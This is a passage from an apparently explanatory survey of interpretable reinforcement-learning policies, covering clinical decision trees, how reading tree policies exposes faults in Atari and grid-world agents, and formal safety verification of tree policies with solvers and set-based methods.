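$$\rho(\pi_{\text{DP}}) - \rho(\pi_{\text{baseline}}) \;\ge\; -\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ρ is the return, V_max is the highest possible return, N is the minimum count, and C(N) is the number of state-action pairs that reach it. The formula limits how much worse the new policy can be. Despite the name "safe policy improvement", it doesn't guarantee a gain.

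The limits on loss are loose at realistic sample sizes. Consider an example with eight states, three treatments, a discount factor of 0.9, a highest return of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, in which ten state-treatment pairs reach the minimum count. If that minimum is 20, the limit is about 5, which is more than the policy could possibly lose. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 53,000 examples of each pair. The corresponding term in SPIBB's guarantee, before any estimated gain is included, is about 45, and reducing it to 0.1 takes around 4 million examples of each pair. A minimum of 20 or 50 is therefore a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

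In a test on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues set the minimum at 50 and compared each patient with similar recorded cases. Their policy deferred more than 95 per cent of the time and was the only one tested with a higher estimated return than the clinicians'. They argue that doctors can quickly review so few changes. But because this version of the method goes back to the stored data for each patient, doctors can review each recommendation but have no compact set of rules to read in advance.

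*Policy Learning with Abstention* proposes a related method that finds a set of near-optimal policies and abstains where they disagree. This could help when choosing between B and C, where a count alone doesn't show how close the decision is.

### Trees built from clinicians' own choices

A tree can also describe the baseline. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits trees to clinicians' decisions about antibiotics and brain scans to understand current practice. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits a tree that predicts which treatment clinicians choose, then forms a new policy by recommending the most common treatment in each leaf. Other versions allow any of the k most common treatments, or choose the one among them with the best recorded outcome, as in the example above.

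Matsson and colleagues studied 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis in an American registry and 11,482 people with sepsis in an intensive-care database. The arthritis policies choose among eight types of therapy at visits several months apart. The sepsis policies choose among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses every four hours for the first day.

Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug, so an ordinary decision tree split mainly on the previous treatment and repeated the same rules in several branches. Matsson and colleagues therefore used separate trees for the first treatment, the decision whether to switch, and the choice of new treatment. On a standard accuracy scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the combined trees scored 94.9 at predicting clinicians' choices, compared with 91.8 for a neural network that used the full patient history.

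They repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of the data. The table shows the average estimated values on the test patients and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle half of the splits. The paper calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they are narrower than the usual 95 per cent intervals. For arthritis, the value is 10 minus a disease-activity score. For sepsis, it is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

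| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective patients | Sepsis value | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Best outcome among top 3 | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
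| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

The number of effective patients measures how much data supports an estimate. It is the squared sum of the patients' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. Five patients with weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 count as about 1.1, because one patient has 96% of the total weight.

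Random treatment has the highest estimated value for sepsis, equivalent to 99 per cent survival, compared with about 86 per cent under current practice. This estimate is not credible because it rests on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The estimates for the offline reinforcement-learning policies rest on little more data, so they can't show whether those policies are better or worse than the trees.

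The best-supported result is for arthritis. Giving the most common treatment leads to an estimated average disease-activity score of 9.3, compared with 11.1 under current practice. A score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The estimate is based on the equivalent of 406 patients. For sepsis, the estimated range for the most common treatment includes the value of current practice, so any improvement is uncertain. Choosing treatments by their recorded outcomes appears better in both diseases, but those estimates are based on far less data.

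Matsson and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee that such policies outperform current practice". They aim for a policy that people can read and can evaluate with the available data. They are right not to guarantee more, because the most common treatment in the clinical leaf had the worst outcomes.

### Hidden causes and harmed groups

Hidden confounding could also make the outcomes in the clinical leaf misleading. It occurs when something missing from the records affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose 35 of the 100 patients have a mild form of the disease and 65 a severe form, and doctors can see the difference but nobody records it. Mild cases have a mean outcome of 0.9 and severe ones 0.3, whatever the treatment.

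| Treatment | Mild cases | Severe cases | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 0.4 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

These match the recorded averages exactly, even though the treatments make no difference. Switching everyone to C would change nothing here, and it would do harm if C were slightly worse for severe cases. Data from more patients would only make the misleading averages more precise. Importance weights don't help, because they adjust only for what the records contain.

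Matsson and colleagues assume that the records include every such cause, but they acknowledge that some may be missing and warn that this could inflate the estimates for policies that choose by outcome. The estimate for the most-common-treatment policy could be inflated too. Arthritis patients who stay on one drug may be doing well in ways that the disease-activity score doesn't capture, which would make staying look better than it is. A readable tree helps somewhat, because a doctor can look at its tests and ask what else influenced the decision.

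This kind of confounding doesn't arise when a program made the recorded decisions using only recorded variables. A decision tree that occasionally chose at random and logged the probability of each choice would therefore give better evidence than doctors' notes, although the random choices would carry some risk.

A change can harm some patients even when its estimated benefit is correct, because all these methods compare averages. Suppose the treatments do differ, and current practice gives everyone in the leaf an expected outcome of about 0.51. Switching to B raises it to 0.7 for 80 patients and lowers it to 0.2 for the other 20, who are older. The new average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. With enough data, the change would pass a test of average return, although one patient in five would be much worse off.

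A hospital could test each group separately, but older patients make up only a fifth of the leaf, so it would need about five times as many records to test them with the same sample size. Testing ten groups at a 5 per cent error rate each could raise the chance of at least one mistake to as much as 50 per cent. Doctors can read the tree to see which patients a changed leaf covers, but if the tree never tests age, they can't tell from the rule "give B" that older patients will do worse.

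## What people can find and fix by reading a policy

A doctor can read the rule "give B" and know exactly what it recommends but have little idea how patients will fare under it. Reading a policy can mean working out its action in one state, understanding its rules as a whole, or predicting what will happen over many steps. Saulières similarly groups explanation methods by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the entire policy.

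### One action and many steps

Mountain car is another standard test problem. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. Marton and colleagues print a tree for this task whose main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Simplified to three nodes, it looks like this:

```
            velocity > 0 ?
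             /          \
           yes           no
           /               \
  accelerate right    accelerate left
```

The tree uses one comparison to select the action in any state, but how the car moves also depends on the hill. The car starts at rest, so the tree first sends it left, away from the goal. The left slope slows the car until it rolls back. Its velocity is then positive, so the engine pushes right. Each swing goes higher until the car reaches the top.

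Doubling the engine's power would make the task easier, but this tree would then fail. In Gymnasium's version of the problem, full throttle changes the car's velocity by 0.0015 per step and the steepest slope changes it by 0.0025. With full throttle doubled to 0.003, the car could drive straight up the hill. Under this tree, however, it accelerates left from rest, climbs the left slope without rolling back, and stops at the wall at the end of the track. Its velocity is then zero, so the tree keeps accelerating it left into the wall. A reader can't predict this failure from the tree alone.

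How well people can understand a whole policy also depends on its size. Any path through a tree is a list of tests, but even experts can fail to follow a large tree, as with the early chess trees associated with the computer scientist Donald Michie. Very small trees can be revealing. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied neural agents for Atari games into trees, two of which had only a single leaf. These two trees matched the agents they copied perfectly, because those agents took the same action in every state. A reader can see immediately that such an agent in Ms. Pac-Man isn't reacting to the ghosts.

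### The enemy paddle in Pong

The fullest account of a fault that people found by reading a policy comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all information must pass through quantities that people have named. Their agents, called SCoBots, have one bottleneck for objects and another for relations between objects:

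1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of functions calculates relations, such as the distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER then copies it into a decision tree.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down and tries to hit a ball past the enemy's paddle. The SCoBot scored 17.2 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player. When Delfosse and colleagues traced one of its decisions through the tree, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

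This works because the enemy paddle follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded positions every ten frames. The correlation between the vertical positions of the enemy paddle and the ball was 99.6 per cent. They suggest that the agent relied on the paddle because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes the paddle a more reliable signal.

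They tested the finding by changing the game. In one version the enemy keeps playing but is invisible, and in another it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the enemy hidden, both the SCoBot and ordinary neural agents that learned from the screen image played no better than at random. Researchers often inspect neural agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision. The maps had highlighted the player, the ball and the enemy, which seems sensible for Pong, but they didn't show that the agents would fail without the enemy.

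To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained it again. They also removed some other inputs, such as colours, so the enemy isn't the only difference between the two agents. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could play when the enemy was invisible. The two agents' average scores in the ordinary game are practically the same, given a spread of nearly 2 points around each. A test of average return in that game would therefore have missed the first agent's dependence on the enemy, however many episodes it covered.

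After reading the tree, the researchers suspected that the policy relied on the enemy, and they confirmed this by hiding the enemy. But they had built the agent and knew the game well, so the case doesn't show how often other readers would notice this kind of reliance. Whether the reliance is a fault depends on where the policy will be used, since it does no harm against an enemy that always follows the ball.

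Delfosse and colleagues also used their named quantities to correct badly chosen rewards. In Skiing, where the player should pass between pairs of flags, agents received large penalties because they couldn't connect the reward at the end of a run with the flags they had passed. A first correction rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this, and the score rose from about −23,000 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human. People could read every term in the first correction, but its effect became clear only when the agent acted on it.

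### A tree that followed the wall

Marton and colleagues describe a case in which a tree was read before it showed any sign of failure. In DistShift, a small grid world, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree, which tests what occupies the squares near the agent, solved the task consistently.

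The tree mainly kept an empty square on the agent's left, which in practice made the agent follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava. Following the wall happens to lead to the goal in this layout. The tree had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around lava, so Marton and colleagues expected it to fail in other layouts. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree recognised the goal and moved the agent into it.

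Here a reader can foresee behaviour over many steps because the world is simple enough to trace the agent's path on paper. This method would not work for a walking robot. The test also favoured the method, since DistShift was designed to expose agents that learn the wrong goal. Marton and colleagues note that neural policies fail in the same way. Testing on a few random layouts would have exposed the failure in those policies too, but only if someone had thought to move the goal.

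### Editing the rules by hand

A person can edit a single rule that looks wrong, whereas retraining can also change rules that were working well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with trees written as short Python programs. One of its Pong programs used the enemy's vertical position in one of six tests. The researchers changed only that variable, replacing it with the ball's vertical position. The edited program played as well as the original in the ordinary game and no longer got worse when the enemy stopped moving. The old threshold still worked because the two positions are nearly always equal. A swap between less similar variables would probably need a new threshold as well.

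In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that should rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for each diver collected, so the agent didn't bring them to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. Because the line comes first, it overrides every other rule whenever its condition holds, including any rule that avoids an enemy. The rescue figure doesn't measure the effect of overriding those rules. Even an edit that is easy to read can have effects that people can find only through simulation or proof. Bastani and colleagues, for example, proved that their hand-repaired Pong tree was safe.

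People can also use their knowledge of a task to divide it into parts. In Tennis, no single small tree matched the neural network. The player is sometimes above the net on the screen and sometimes below it, so the researchers made one 32-node tree for each side and a rule to switch between them. Together, the two trees did better than a single tree of 32 or 64 nodes.

A short program can still be hard to understand. The researchers also copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. Their program has only a handful of tests and reproduces the expert's actions exactly, and an agricultural specialist agreed that its variables make sense. But it tests the date only as part of a difference, nitrogen minus the number of days since planting. It also tests nitrogen minus the weight of the grain and nitrogen minus biomass. Someone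 who didn't know the original rule would struggle to work out the three dates from the program. Tests on differences are natural in Pong, where they measure the distance between two objects, but they are confusing when the two quantities have different units.

### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with people are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues compared the readability of their small policies by computing time and file size. They first rewrote every policy as a plain Python program with each operation spelled out. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, because ready-made software hides the extra work that larger policies require.

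No type of policy was best on every task. In LunarLander a small network offered the best balance between return and readability on both measures, and in Pong a tree did. Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by noting that earlier user studies reached similar conclusions, finding trees easier to understand than equations. This is somewhat reassuring, but several of those studies concerned classifiers, which don't require people to predict the result of a sequence of actions.

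Neither measure reflects what the variables mean. The rewritten programs refer to variables by number, so a tree that tests a lander's speed and height scores the same as one of equal size that tests two unlabelled quantities. Kohler and colleagues also tried adding up the computing time over a whole episode. This total measures the work of calculating every action, but a person could do all of it and still not know beforehand where the actions would lead.

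### What studies with people have tested

Most user studies ask people to predict an action. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a cart-pole tree, a list of rules and a neural network, and asked them to trace each policy in five states. People finished sooner with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to use and interpret. The network was simplified, and participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up. The analysis covers ratings and times, so it doesn't establish that people made fewer mistakes with the tree.

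*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger experiment that did count correct answers. In it, 231 people watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and chose from five options what the car would do next. They answered four questions without help and four with an explanation of the car's policy, presented as a tree, a program, a text or a simplified text. With a tree, people got about 1.1 more of the four assisted questions right than with the text, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text.

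Nevertheless, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little computing experience predicted better with it. The format that people like best can therefore differ from the one that helps them most, and the best format for engineers may be wrong for the public. Before answering the questions, some participants watched a video of the car crashing and others watched it reach the finish, with the same policy driving in both. Those who saw it succeed viewed the explanation more favourably. One lucky or unlucky episode can thus affect people's opinions even when they can read the rules.

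Other studies are weaker evidence. The editable Python programs received the highest ratings for interpretability and trust when their developers asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate several kinds of Pong policy. However, the practitioners were not tested on what the policies would do. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used a questionnaire of 144 questions about logic rules drawn from robot policies. People did better than guessing, but the paper calls the experiment minimal.

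Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The questions used a version of the tree cut to three levels of tests to make it readable, but the reported return came from the full tree. Someone who traces the short version correctly may still be wrong about what the full tree does. The printed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first, so it is unclear how the questions correspond to that tree.

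The safety argument depends on people being able to find faults by reading a policy, but none of these studies hid a fault in a policy and asked people to find it. The evidence that people can do this comes from researchers who examined their own agents, as in Pong and DistShift, and such reports leave out the faults that nobody noticed. A proper test would give some people the tree and others only videos and scores, then count both the faults found and the false alarms. The tree may or may not help, since advice from a tree didn't reliably improve people's understanding in the power-plant study.

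### What the tree takes for granted

All the readable rules so far depend on inputs from another system. Suppose a camera system measures the angular velocity for the three-node cart-pole tree and its reading is always 0.1 too high. When the pole is turning slowly to the left, at a true velocity between −0.1 and 0, the tree pushes right instead of left. Someone reading the tree would not find this error, because it is in the camera system.

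The Atari studies mostly avoid this problem. Delfosse and colleagues use OCAtari, a program that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory and hardly ever makes mistakes. To imitate a real detector, they made it miss objects 5 per cent of the time and added random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with these errors did noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, Kangaroo. But these agents were neural networks, so the test doesn't show how much such errors would affect the trees.

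Trees may well be more sensitive, because a small error near a threshold can change the action completely. The Skiing tree turns right in one state because the horizontal distance to a flag is more than 15 pixels. If the true distance is 12 pixels and the positions of the skier and the flag have independent errors of this size, the measured distance exceeds 15 about 24 per cent of the time. Objects can also be missed entirely. If misses are independent, at least one of the three moving objects in Pong would be absent in about one frame in seven.

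An input can also be missing. If the list of objects in Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, no policy that uses the list can respond to low oxygen. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background and leave them out. Someone reading the tree can see which variables it tests, but has to know the game to realise that an important one was never available. Missing relations can also hurt performance. Without ready-made relations such as distance, SCoBot trees did worse in six of the nine games, while neural networks, which can compute relations from their inputs, were clearly affected in only one.

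When a policy's inputs are learned features, people may learn very little even from reading it perfectly. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to reduce the screen in Ms. Pac-Man to 16 numbers, then build a tree on them. In one state, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above its threshold (6.81 against 0.81), while feature 7 (0 against 1.97) and feature 11 (11.71 against 20.08) are below theirs. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the decision in plain English, it only restated these comparisons. Readers can check the explanation, but it doesn't tell them whether a ghost was nearby. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack clear meanings, and contrast them with LunarLander, where the tree tests quantities such as vertical speed and angle.

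A learned feature may be labeled "ball" even when the detector that produces it hasn't found the ball. Checking the detector requires images for which the correct output is known, including unusual cases, such as a ball that overlaps a paddle or flickers out of view. Reading the tree can't replace this check, because the tree handles correct and incorrect outputs the same way.

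## Proving that a tree policy is safe

Reading a policy and testing it both leave gaps. A reader can overlook a fault, and a test covers only the episodes that somebody runs. A proof can cover every starting state in a range, even though the range contains infinitely many. It needs five things:

- the policy
- a model of how the environment moves
- a set of starting states
- a safety property
- a verification horizon, which is the number of steps that the proof covers

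For cart-pole, the last three could be the usual starting states, the 12-degree limit on the pole's angle and a horizon of 200 steps.

Proving that a tree policy is safe requires a model of the environment's dynamics, which is often missing. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree never loses. They instead proved this for a tree that plays a toy version of the game.

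### One formula for every path

In toy Pong, a ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. The state has five variables, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and the tree's action is the same for every state in a leaf. The state space therefore divides into regions where the next state is a linear function of the current one.

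This lets a verifier write all possible games as one formula and give it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formula describes a game that goes wrong:

$$s_0 \in Y_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} s_t = f\bigl(s_{t-1}, \pi(s_{t-1})\bigr) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} s_t \notin Y_0$$

Here Y₀ is the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the box, f is the model, π is the tree, and ∧ means "and". In words, the ball starts in the upper half, moves by the rules for 40 steps and never comes back to the upper half. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again from the new position, so a formula about 40 steps proves that the player never loses. (The paper's printed formula joins the rules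 of movement with "or" where it needs "and". Taken literally, it would let the ball move anywhere.)

The 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 10⁴⁸. When Z3, the solver that Bastani and colleagues used, finds that a few choices contradict each other, it rules out every sequence that contains them, so it does not try the sequences one by one.

Z3 found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, in which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a test node at the root by hand to override the tree's poor action in that region. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, with no change to the tree. Each check took just under 5 seconds.

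The proof assumes that the ball always moves up or down by at least one unit per step. It does not cover slower balls, which might take more than 40 steps to return.

### Moving a set of states through the tree

Another method tracks whole sets of states instead of searching for a single bad path. Suppose the state is one number, x, and the policy has one test. If x is less than 0, the policy adds 0.3 to it; otherwise, it subtracts 0.2. x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and the safety property is that x stays between −0.35 and 0.35.

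The starting interval lies on both sides of the tree's threshold, so the verifier splits it at 0. The negative piece, [−0.1, 0), where the round bracket means that 0 is excluded, moves up by 0.3 and becomes [0.2, 0.3). The other piece, [0, 0.1], moves down by 0.2 and becomes [−0.2, −0.1]. The verifier then repeats the procedure on both pieces.

| Step | Possible values of x |
|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.1, 0.1] |
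| 1 | [−0.2, −0.1] and [0.2, 0.3) |
| 2 | [0, 0.2] |
| 3 | [−0.2, 0] |
| 4 | −0.2 and [0.1, 0.3) |
| 5 | [−0.1, 0.1] |

No value in the table breaks the limit, so the system is safe for five steps. After five steps the set is the starting interval again, so the same sets repeat forever and the system is always safe.

An inductive invariant gives the same result without listing the steps. The set [−0.2, 0.3) is one, and it contains every starting state and lies within the limits. States in [−0.2, 0) move to [0.1, 0.3), and states in [0, 0.3) move to [−0.2, 0.1). Both lie inside the original set, so a system that starts in the set can never leave it. Calculating one step is therefore enough to prove safety at every future step.

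The difficulty is finding a suitable set. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] also contains the starting states and lies within the limits, but the system moves from −0.05 to 0.25, which is outside the interval. This interval is therefore not an invariant, though the system may still be safe.

### Why "safe" is a proof and "unsafe" may be a false alarm

In one dimension, the verifier can calculate the sets of possible states exactly. In cart-pole, the set soon has a curved shape in four dimensions, so verifiers replace it with a simpler, larger set that contains it, a method called over-approximation. If the larger set never includes a forbidden state, the real system never reaches one, which proves that the policy is safe. If the larger set does include a forbidden state, the policy may still be safe, because the real system may be unable to reach that state.

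Suppose the verifier in the example widens every piece by 0.06 at each end to allow for rounding. After one step, [0.2, 0.3) becomes [0.14, 0.36), which crosses the limit of 0.35. The verifier reports a possible violation, although x never reaches 0.3. If it widened the pieces by only 0.04, the set [−0.24, 0.34) would be an invariant and the proof would succeed. A more precise calculation can therefore change the result from "unsafe" to "safe" for the same policy. Simulating the flagged path can show whether a violation is real.

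A proof also depends on a verifier that works correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. The organisers already know the answers to some of the problems, which helps them expose faulty verifiers. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and can report that a property holds when it finds none. These verdicts are not proofs, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

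### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues checked a three-node tree that balances the pole while moving the cart to the right. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up from every starting state with all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05.

This proof is much weaker than the one for toy Pong. It covers only ten of the episode's 200 steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual rate of 50 steps per second. It still isn't trivial, because pushing constantly in one direction would tip a standard pole past 12 degrees in about that time.

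The proof also uses a linear approximation of the real equations of motion. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't account for the error. Bastani and colleagues suggest putting upper and lower bounds on the true motion, and looking for an invariant to remove the ten-step limit.

### Stability and robustness

A controller is stable if the system settles at its goal from every state in some surrounding region. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is positive everywhere except at the goal and decreases along every path the system takes. Neither the cart-pole tree nor the network it copied was stable, even though both had perfect returns, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole up, and a pole can stay up forever without coming to rest.

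Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another three-node tree, using a classical controller as the teacher. Each leaf of this tree holds a linear formula that calculates the force from the state, rather than a fixed push. In 3.9 seconds, a program found a Lyapunov function that proves stability for a region containing every state with all variables within 0.03 of zero. Those states make up about 13 per cent of the volume of the usual starting set, in which each variable can be up to 0.05 from zero. This proof also approximates the equations, but more accurately.

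The argument for trees has a gap. It covers only the leaf that contains the upright position, and it keeps only the part of the stable region that lies in this leaf. A path could start in that part and cross into the other leaf before it settles. A strict proof needs a stable region that fits entirely inside the leaf.

Robustness is easier to check because the check needs no model of the environment. A policy is robust by ε at a state if changing every variable by up to ε never changes the action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states, so the verifier finds the distance to the nearest box with a different action. For example, the three-node tree that pushes right when the angular velocity is positive has a robustness of 0.015 at an angular velocity of 0.015.

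Bastani and colleagues calculated the robustness of the 769-node Atari Pong tree at five random states in just under 2.9 seconds each. When they checked a neural network at the same states with Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, four of the checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour.

The difference comes from the number of cases. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. A network with 128 ReLUs has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units, and the verifier may have to check many of them. A tree has one case per leaf, so the Pong tree has 385 cases.

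The comparison isn't exact. The network was trained separately and wasn't the tree's teacher, and Reluplex measured its robustness only to within 0.1, whereas the tree's figures were accurate to 0.00001. Larger trees also take longer to check. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Robustness also doesn't guarantee safety, since a policy that is unaffected by small sensor errors can still steer into a wall.

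### What happens between the steps

All the safety proofs so far check the state only once per step. A drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two checks, and the proof would miss it. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, close this gap with a set-based method. It repeats the following cycle for each control period, the time between one decision of the tree and the next:

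1. Take the set of possible states and pass its bounding box down the tree. If the whole box lies on one side of a threshold, follow that branch. Otherwise split it and follow both.
2. For each piece, enclose every path that the system could take during the control period under the chosen action. The enclosure is a polynomial in time plus a margin for error.
3. Check that the enclosure avoids the forbidden states, and start the next cycle from the states possible at the end of the period.

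If all the states at the start of a cycle lie within sets that the method has already explored, no new states can arise, so the proof holds for all future steps. The same reasoning applied in the one-dimensional example, where the starting interval came back after five steps.

Most of the over-approximation comes from splitting. Suppose the possible states lie on a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the tree tests whether the first variable is below 0.5. The method replaces the line with two boxes, which include states such as (0, 0.5) that are not on the line. The method carries these extra states into the following cycles, and each new split can add more.

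Schilling and colleagues proved that this five-node tree keeps the pole up for ever:

```
            pole angle ≤ −0.014 ?
             /               \
           yes                no
           /                    \
      push left     pole angular velocity ≤ −0.201 ?
                         /               \
                       yes                no
                       /                    \
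                  push left             push right
```

The pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. The proof took 15 seconds according to the paper's table and 40 according to its text. It is much stronger than the ten-step proof because it covers an unlimited number of steps and uses the real equations. But it guarantees only that the pole stays up. The tree doesn't test the cart's position and the proof doesn't limit it, so the cart could still run off the end of a real track.

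The method also proved that a nine-node tree gets the mountain car to the top within 132 steps, and that a 177-node tree flies a simulated quadrotor through a corridor to its goal. In a preliminary attempt, it could not verify a tree for the version of cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

The number of nodes affected the running time less than how often a set of states straddled a threshold. A set that lies on one side of each threshold follows a single path, even in a large tree. A small tree can be hard to verify if the system keeps crossing its thresholds, as happens when a tree balances a pole by switching between left and right. Trees are at a disadvantage here because they can send neighbouring states in opposite directions, while a neural controller with smooth outputs usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps the set together.

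### Why no verifier can handle every tree

Schilling and colleagues also proved that no program can decide, for every tree, whether the system will ever reach a given set of states. This is true even if the environment only adds the tree's action to the state.

Their proof turns a program with two counters and numbered lines into a tree. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. Such programs can simulate any computer. The state consists of the two counters and the current line number. The tree tests the line number to find the instruction, tests a counter if necessary, and reaches a leaf whose action carries out the instruction. If line 3 adds 1 to the first counter, the leaf's action is (1, 0, 1), which also moves the program to line 4. The "stop" instruction sets the line number to 0.

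If line 0 is the forbidden state, the system is safe exactly when the program never stops. Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. A verifier that worked for every tree would be such a method, so none can exist. Any given verifier will therefore fail on some trees, though proofs for particular trees are still possible, such as those for toy Pong and the five-node cart-pole tree.

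With a finite horizon, a program can always decide the question for these simple environments, but it may take an impractically long time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A program needs little memory here because it can simulate one path at a time and store only the current state and a step counter. It can still take very long, because a horizon written with only 30 digits is an enormous number of steps. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every problem in PSPACE.

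Set-based verification can become impractical much sooner, because it keeps every piece. With three leaves and 25 control periods, the five-node cart-pole tree could produce up to 3²⁵ pieces, or about 847 billion. The proof finished in under a minute because most of these combinations of leaves never occur.

### Verifying many trees at once

A tree-ensemble policy has a group of trees for each action, adds up the outputs of each group, and chooses the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) tried ensembles with up to 30 trees and up to 15 levels of tests. A person could hardly follow how such a policy reaches a decision, but a verifier may still be able to prove it safe.

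Their method groups states by their answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a robot is within one step of a wall. Ten questions give at most 1,024 groups, even if there are infinitely many states. The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can lead from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a group containing a starting state to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

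A chain that reaches an unsafe group may be a false alarm. One arrow may depend on a state in the middle of a group and the next arrow on a state at its edge, so no single path follows both. In that case, the verifier adds a question that separates these states and tries again. It continues until it finds a proof or a real unsafe path, or runs out of time or memory.

Finding the arrows takes most of the computation. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a tool designed for tree ensembles, to find them. It was at least ten times as fast as general-purpose solvers, including Z3, on all but the smallest problems.

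They trained the ensembles to imitate neural networks on planning problems, then tried to verify both with a 12-hour time limit. In one problem, based on an Airbus logistics operation, the policy had to move aircraft parts without filling every storage rack. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks and were faster to verify in all but one of the planning comparisons, often by a factor of ten or more. Some proofs took seconds for the ensemble, while verification of the network hit the time limit.

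Jain and colleagues also studied a small wheeled robot. They copied a network that could drive it into a wall, but the resulting ensembles were safe because they turned the robot away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it.

### How far neural verification has come

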